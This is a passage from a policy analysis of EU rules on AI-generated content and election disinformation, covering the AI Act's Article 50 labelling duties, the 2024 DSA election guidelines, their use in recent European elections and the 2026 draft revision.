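| Visible deepfake label | Platforms should consider it | Compulsory for deployers |
| Label on AI-written text | Recommended only in advertising | Compulsory for deployers on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
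| Limits on amplification | Platforms should consider them | No duty |
| Fact-checking | Recommended | No duty |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, changed the dates shortly before the law took effect. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 were given until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Providers of newer systems had to comply from August, and deployers got no extra time for visible labels. As of early December 2026, the marking duty has therefore covered older generators for only a few days.

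The European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that a deepfake must closely resemble a person, object, place or event that exists or could plausibly exist, and must falsely appear authentic. The imaginary Nawrocki supporters could meet this test. Deployers must tell people that content is a deepfake when they first encounter it. People must be able to notice the disclosure without special software, so the provider's hidden watermark is not enough. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes in evidently satirical or artistic work, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

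The largest gap concerns private individuals. According to the same page, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media falls outside the Act, unless the activity is professional, for example because it regularly earns them money. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 were stricter and, according to an article on Mondaq, denied the personal-use exemption to published deepfakes that can affect matters of public interest. Under the page's later reading, the AfD's staff would have to label a realistic fake on the party's account, but a voter who made the same image at home would not. The forger in the example would also have no duty to label the recording if he acted as a private person, although the voice-cloning company would still have to mark it. Whether such private posts carry a visible label depends on the platform and the DSA.

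A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. Providers who sign it commit to making marks as hard to remove as they can and to offering a tool that checks whether content is AI-generated (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Deployers commit to using labels that people notice at once and that are built into the content unless the interface can display them over it. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for several layers of marking, so that a watermark may survive if the metadata is lost.

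The signatory list of the European Commission (2026), updated on 18 November, has 266 names. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the part for providers, but TikTok and xAI, the maker of Grok, have not. Those two must still comply with Article 50, but have to show by other means that they do. Advertising agencies, news sites and the National Bank of Romania have signed the part for deployers, but no recognisable political party has.

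National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the system and the underlying model, or where the system is built into a designated platform or search engine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. None of these authorities can use Article 50 to penalise a falsehood as such. A party that publishes an invented speech by its opponent and clearly labels it as AI-generated has met its duty under that article.

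## How the guidelines were received, used in elections and revised

### Arguments over the 2024 text

GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, welcomed the guidelines for their attention to local context. The European Commission recommends that platforms pass country-specific information to the staff who design election measures, and that they have adequate moderation resources with local language skills (paragraphs 20 and 21). Platforms should also learn each country's campaign periods, candidate deadlines and silence rules (paragraph 43). However, the Commission does not say what ratio of moderators to users would be adequate, so a regulator in a small member state has no benchmark for judging a platform's resources.

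AlgorithmWatch considered the guidelines too weak and too late, while researchers still lacked data and the companies' risk reports were missing. Later events support its criticism of the timing. The first risk reports under the DSA became public in late November 2024, more than five months after the European elections, and vetted researchers could request non-public data under the DSA only from October 2025.

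The Commission had tried to fill part of this gap. In paragraphs 29 and 30 it recommends free access to data on election risks, including data that users can't see on the service, and suggests opening some tools to more people than the researchers who qualify under Article 40. In paragraph 35 it recommends that providers share their fundamental rights assessments with civil society groups as soon as they finish them. This goes further than the law but isn't binding.

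The DSA's binding duties gave the Commission stronger grounds to act than the guidelines did. On 30 April 2024, four days after it formally adopted the guidelines, it opened proceedings against Meta. One reason was that Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow posts in real time, without an adequate replacement before the European elections. Meta closed the tool that August despite the proceedings.

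Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, asked for improvements to the guidelines. Paragraph 26 cites recommendations from both groups as a source for platforms' election measures. This is a modest success, since platforms can instead follow the industry standards listed in the same paragraph.

Zara, at the free-expression research centre CELE, and the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik objected to undefined terms and warned of dangers to free expression. Their criticism of the definitions is fair. The Commission explains what it means by a deepfake and borrows a definition of political advertising from another regulation, but its section on scope defines neither disinformation nor misinformation. Under paragraph 27(g), which is even vaguer, platforms should ensure that advertising does not reward "hateful, (violent) extremist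 or radicalising content" that can influence voters. The brackets leave it unclear whether non-violent extremism counts, and a cautious company could apply the phrase to a lawful radical party.

The guidelines contain some safeguards besides the general references to fundamental rights, though none of them helps a moderator decide what counts as disinformation. Platforms should show that their moderation does not affect the equality of candidates (paragraph 32). Paragraph 45 limits contacts between platforms and national authorities to sharing information that helps each side with its own work, and recommends that both report on these contacts openly. A ministry that used such a meeting to demand the removal of an opponent's lawful post would go beyond that purpose.

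*The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, argues that the DSA compels censorship worldwide. It criticises the DSA as a whole. The charge fits the election guidelines better on the visibility of content than on its removal, because the Commission recommends making some lawful falsehoods less prominent but leaves each provider to decide which lawful content to ban.

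### The guidelines in four elections

In paragraph 63 of the guidelines, the Commission described the June 2024 European elections as a "crucial test case" for democratic resilience. On 24 April, it rehearsed responses to fictional incidents with platforms, national regulators and civil society groups. EU officials later reported that no major disinformation incident had disrupted the vote.

The absence of a "major incident" is weak evidence that the guidelines worked. They had applied for only 41 days, and nobody knows how the same election would have gone without them. It also does not rule out lesser problems, such as the unlabelled AI content that far-right parties used in six countries, which shows that labelling had not become routine by June 2024.

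Romania's presidential election followed five months later. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who campaigned largely on TikTok, won the first round on 24 November 2024, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December. According to the DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, Romanian intelligence services uncovered a coordinated TikTok campaign involving more than 25,000 accounts. TikTok said it had banned over 26,000 accounts belonging to a network.

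On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. It is examining how the company managed the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommender system, and how it handled political advertising and paid political content. AI-generated content was not among the grounds. A platform could label every deepfake and still miss thousands of coordinated accounts promoting genuine videos. The advice relevant to Romania is in paragraph 27, where the Commission recommends testing recommender systems for manipulation, detecting networks of fake accounts and giving influencers a way to declare paid political content. The Commission also recommends that platforms that ban political advertising, as TikTok does, have an effective way to enforce the ban.

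The account figures don't show how many voters the campaign reached or persuaded. TikTok's figure is also its own count, and it excludes any accounts the company missed. In November 2026, *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from EU DisinfoLab, an organisation that tracks disinformation, reported preliminary findings by the Commission against TikTok's "For You" feed. These findings are not a final decision, so they don't settle what happened in Romania.

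Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025, with only a few months to prepare. In January the German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, rehearsed election scenarios with large platforms. Alvarado Rincón's *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy* treats the vote as a key test of the DSA and lists AI misuse, disinformation, biased algorithms and irregularities in paid political advertising among the problems. The DSA Observatory adds that relevant profiles reportedly lacked election labels.

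The German case is more informative about AI content than the Romanian one because the AfD posted its AI images, most of them unlabelled, publicly on its official accounts. A platform could have checked a few dozen such accounts by hand. But a count of unlabelled posts does not show whether they changed any votes or whether labels would have made a difference.

In Poland's presidential election that spring, observers saw attempts to impersonate candidates. The Commission had recommended that platforms prohibit such impersonation. The DSA Observatory found that platforms claimed to have effective measures against this kind of deception. Outsiders need the companies' own figures to check such claims.

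### Reports after the vote

The Commission asks for such figures in paragraphs 59 to 62. After each election, a provider should review whether its measures worked and whether it met its own performance targets before, during and after the vote. It should consider what researchers, civil society groups and fact-checkers observed, and may also consult election observers.

The report should give the average and distribution of response times, for breaches of the provider's rules and for posts that users or outside groups flagged. The distribution matters because a low average can include some very long delays. If a platform answers 99 reports within an hour but takes five days to answer the hundredth, a forged recording posted just before the vote, the average is only about two hours. The report should also cover the number of breaches of election policies, instances of manipulation and the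 reach of media literacy campaigns.

The Commission may require the provider to submit the report in confidence. It recommends that the provider also publish a version describing its actions, any incidents, and how quickly and effectively it worked with outside groups, but it sets no deadline for publication. A provider could therefore publish its account of a June election the following spring, when few people would still be interested and the next campaign might already be under way.

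Signatories of the Code on Disinformation have published election chapters in their regular transparency reports, using a template mentioned in paragraph 62. These chapters overlap in part with the report described in paragraph 61, but a chapter that lists campaigns and removals without the distribution of response times does not meet that description. Companies write the chapters to meet commitments under the Code, which do not bind X because it left the Code in 2023.

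In paragraph 73 the Commission also offers to review a provider's measures before and after particular elections. Providers take part voluntarily, and the Commission bases its feedback on information they supply. It states that the review is not a full assessment of compliance, so a favourable one would not protect a company from a later investigation.

### The regulators' toolkit and the Spanish election

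In 2025, the European Board for Digital Services and the Commission compiled a toolkit for the national coordinators, whereas the guidelines advise companies. The Board's working group on the integrity of the information space produced the toolkit. Slovakia's media regulator led the work, and the coordinators of Italy, France, Germany, Ireland and Estonia contributed.

The toolkit is a menu of optional activities in four areas:

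- **Contacts:** coordinators find out which authorities, platforms, parties and researchers matter in an election, and hold round tables before the vote.
- **Public information:** they help voters find accurate information and tell candidates how the DSA can protect them.
- **Monitoring:** they help researchers get data, watch political advertising and report on lessons afterwards.
- **Incidents:** they set up protocols, connect organisations to the channels for urgent reports, rehearse and handle complaints.

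Because snap elections leave little time, the Board advises coordinators to prioritise contacts and incident response. It describes the toolkit as a way to make this work more transparent, but restricts the specific examples, case studies and methods to internal use. The public can therefore read that a coordinator might hold a rehearsal, without learning how an earlier one went or what it revealed.

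The toolkit also sets clear limits on the coordinators' role. Only the Commission can enforce the largest services' duty to reduce election risks. Coordinators share information, bring people together and explain the DSA's tools. A coordinator who sees a platform ignoring many false claims of fraud can alert the Commission, but can't order the platform to change its recommender system.

Spain's coordinator was weaker still when the country held a general election on 29 November 2026. In 2025, the Commission had decided to take Spain to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to give its coordinator the powers the DSA requires. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 2 December reports that the coordinator lacked the powers to press platforms to act while fact-checkers were issuing warnings.

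The Spanish fact-checking alliance Comprobado found that a quarter of the disinformation it debunked was unfounded claims of fraud, such as rigged counts and manipulated voter lists. AI-generated videos and fake polls targeted candidates on all sides. Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking outlet, found fraud claims in one in five of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election, with a surge in the last week of the campaign. Neither figure measures what the average voter saw, because Comprobado's is a share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers chose to examine and Newtral's is a share of videos rather than views.

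More powers for the coordinator would have solved only part of the problem. Under Article 9 of the DSA, national authorities can order a platform to act against specific illegal content, but unfounded claims that someone rigged the count are often lawful. Limiting their spread is a matter of systemic risk, for which the Commission is responsible. The 2024 guidelines also treat such claims unevenly, because paragraph 40(a) covers them only if AI generated them. For other claims of this kind, platforms have to rely on the general advice on disinformation in paragraph 27.

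### From Macron's letter to the 2026 draft

Plans for new guidance on AI in elections predate the Spanish vote by at least a year. *Online services to get crisis protocol, AI poll guidance* (Brandstätter, Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2025) reported that a draft of the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's programme against information manipulation, included these plans. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to ask for an urgent update of the election guidelines. He wanted stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a stronger role for member states, according to *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026).

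The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* presents the update as a response to a call for a "swift revision" from the European Council, the EU's heads of state or government, but does not date the call. The leaders' conclusions of 19 March 2026 do not include it. They ask the Commission only to make full use of the DSA's instruments against disinformation and other systemic risks (European Council, 2026, paragraph 58). A later summit is more likely to be the source. The leaders met on 15 and 16 October, and the European Council (2026) published its conclusions less than four weeks before the draft came out.

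The Commission opened the consultation on the draft revised guidelines on 10 November, citing more sophisticated manipulation and new technology, especially generative AI (European Commission, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). The draft draws on two years of experience with the DSA and the Code on Disinformation, including the rapid response system, which the Code's signatories had not yet set up when the Commission wrote the 2024 text.

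The draft has five main changes, some of which go further beyond the 2024 guidelines than others:

| Subject | 2024 guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign manipulation | Detect and disrupt manipulation in good time | Detect coordinated fake behaviour early and dismantle the networks behind it |
| Recommender systems | Assess them regularly and consider adversarial tests | Assess suspicious trends before they go viral, test before every national election and record changes made in the six months before a vote |
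| Deepfakes | Consider clear labels that stay on when users share the content on the platform | Label clearly, keep labels when users share the content and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Candidates | Have rules against impersonation and keep in contact with campaigns | Provide dedicated channels and deal swiftly with threats, harassment and impersonation, on equal terms for all candidates |
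| Reporting | Review measures after the election and publish a version, with no deadline | Report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days and publish a version |

The lasting label is the least new item, since paragraph 40(b)(iii) already recommends it within a platform. The draft would go further than the existing guidelines if it also covered sharing between services, but the Commission's description of the draft does not mention that.

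The recommendation to remove illegal deepfakes quickly is more specific than anything in the 2024 guidelines, which refer to the DSA's general procedures for illegal content. A fabricated recording may break a defamation or election law in one member state but be legal in another, and the platform may have only hours to find out which rules apply. A lawful deepfake of a candidate would need a label but would not fall under the recommendation.

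The record of changes to recommender systems could be the most useful addition. After the first round in Romania, the Commission had to order TikTok to preserve documents about its recommender system. With a dated log, investigators could check whether a candidate's sudden rise followed a change by the company or came from accounts manipulating an unchanged system. They would still need other evidence to identify those accounts, but the log would narrow their search.

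The 30-day deadline fixes an obvious weakness in paragraphs 59 to 62, and national authorities also receive the reports. If it had applied to Spain's election, platforms would have to report by 29 December 2026. The change would give coordinators more information but not enforcement powers, so it meets only part of Macron's request.

The European Commission also responds to the charge of censorship. It says the draft is content-neutral, contains no request to delete lawful content and does not single out any viewpoint. This addresses removal, but the 2024 text also raised concerns about demoting lawful posts that platforms or fact-checkers consider false. Politicians will probably not be reassured that their posts stay online if almost nobody sees them.

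Stakeholders had two weeks to comment, half as long as in 2024. The Board discussed the revision on 19 November, four days before the consultation closed. It "took note" of the work, which is less than an endorsement, and expected adoption before the end of the year (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). It also discussed a protocol for handling incidents under the DSA.

On 2 December EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for the updated guidelines. France elects a president in spring 2027, and Poland also votes that year. If the Commission adopts them by the end of December, platforms will have a little over three months before the French vote. France's media regulator plans to make leading creators on YouTube and social media follow the same pluralism rules as television and radio during the presidential campaign.
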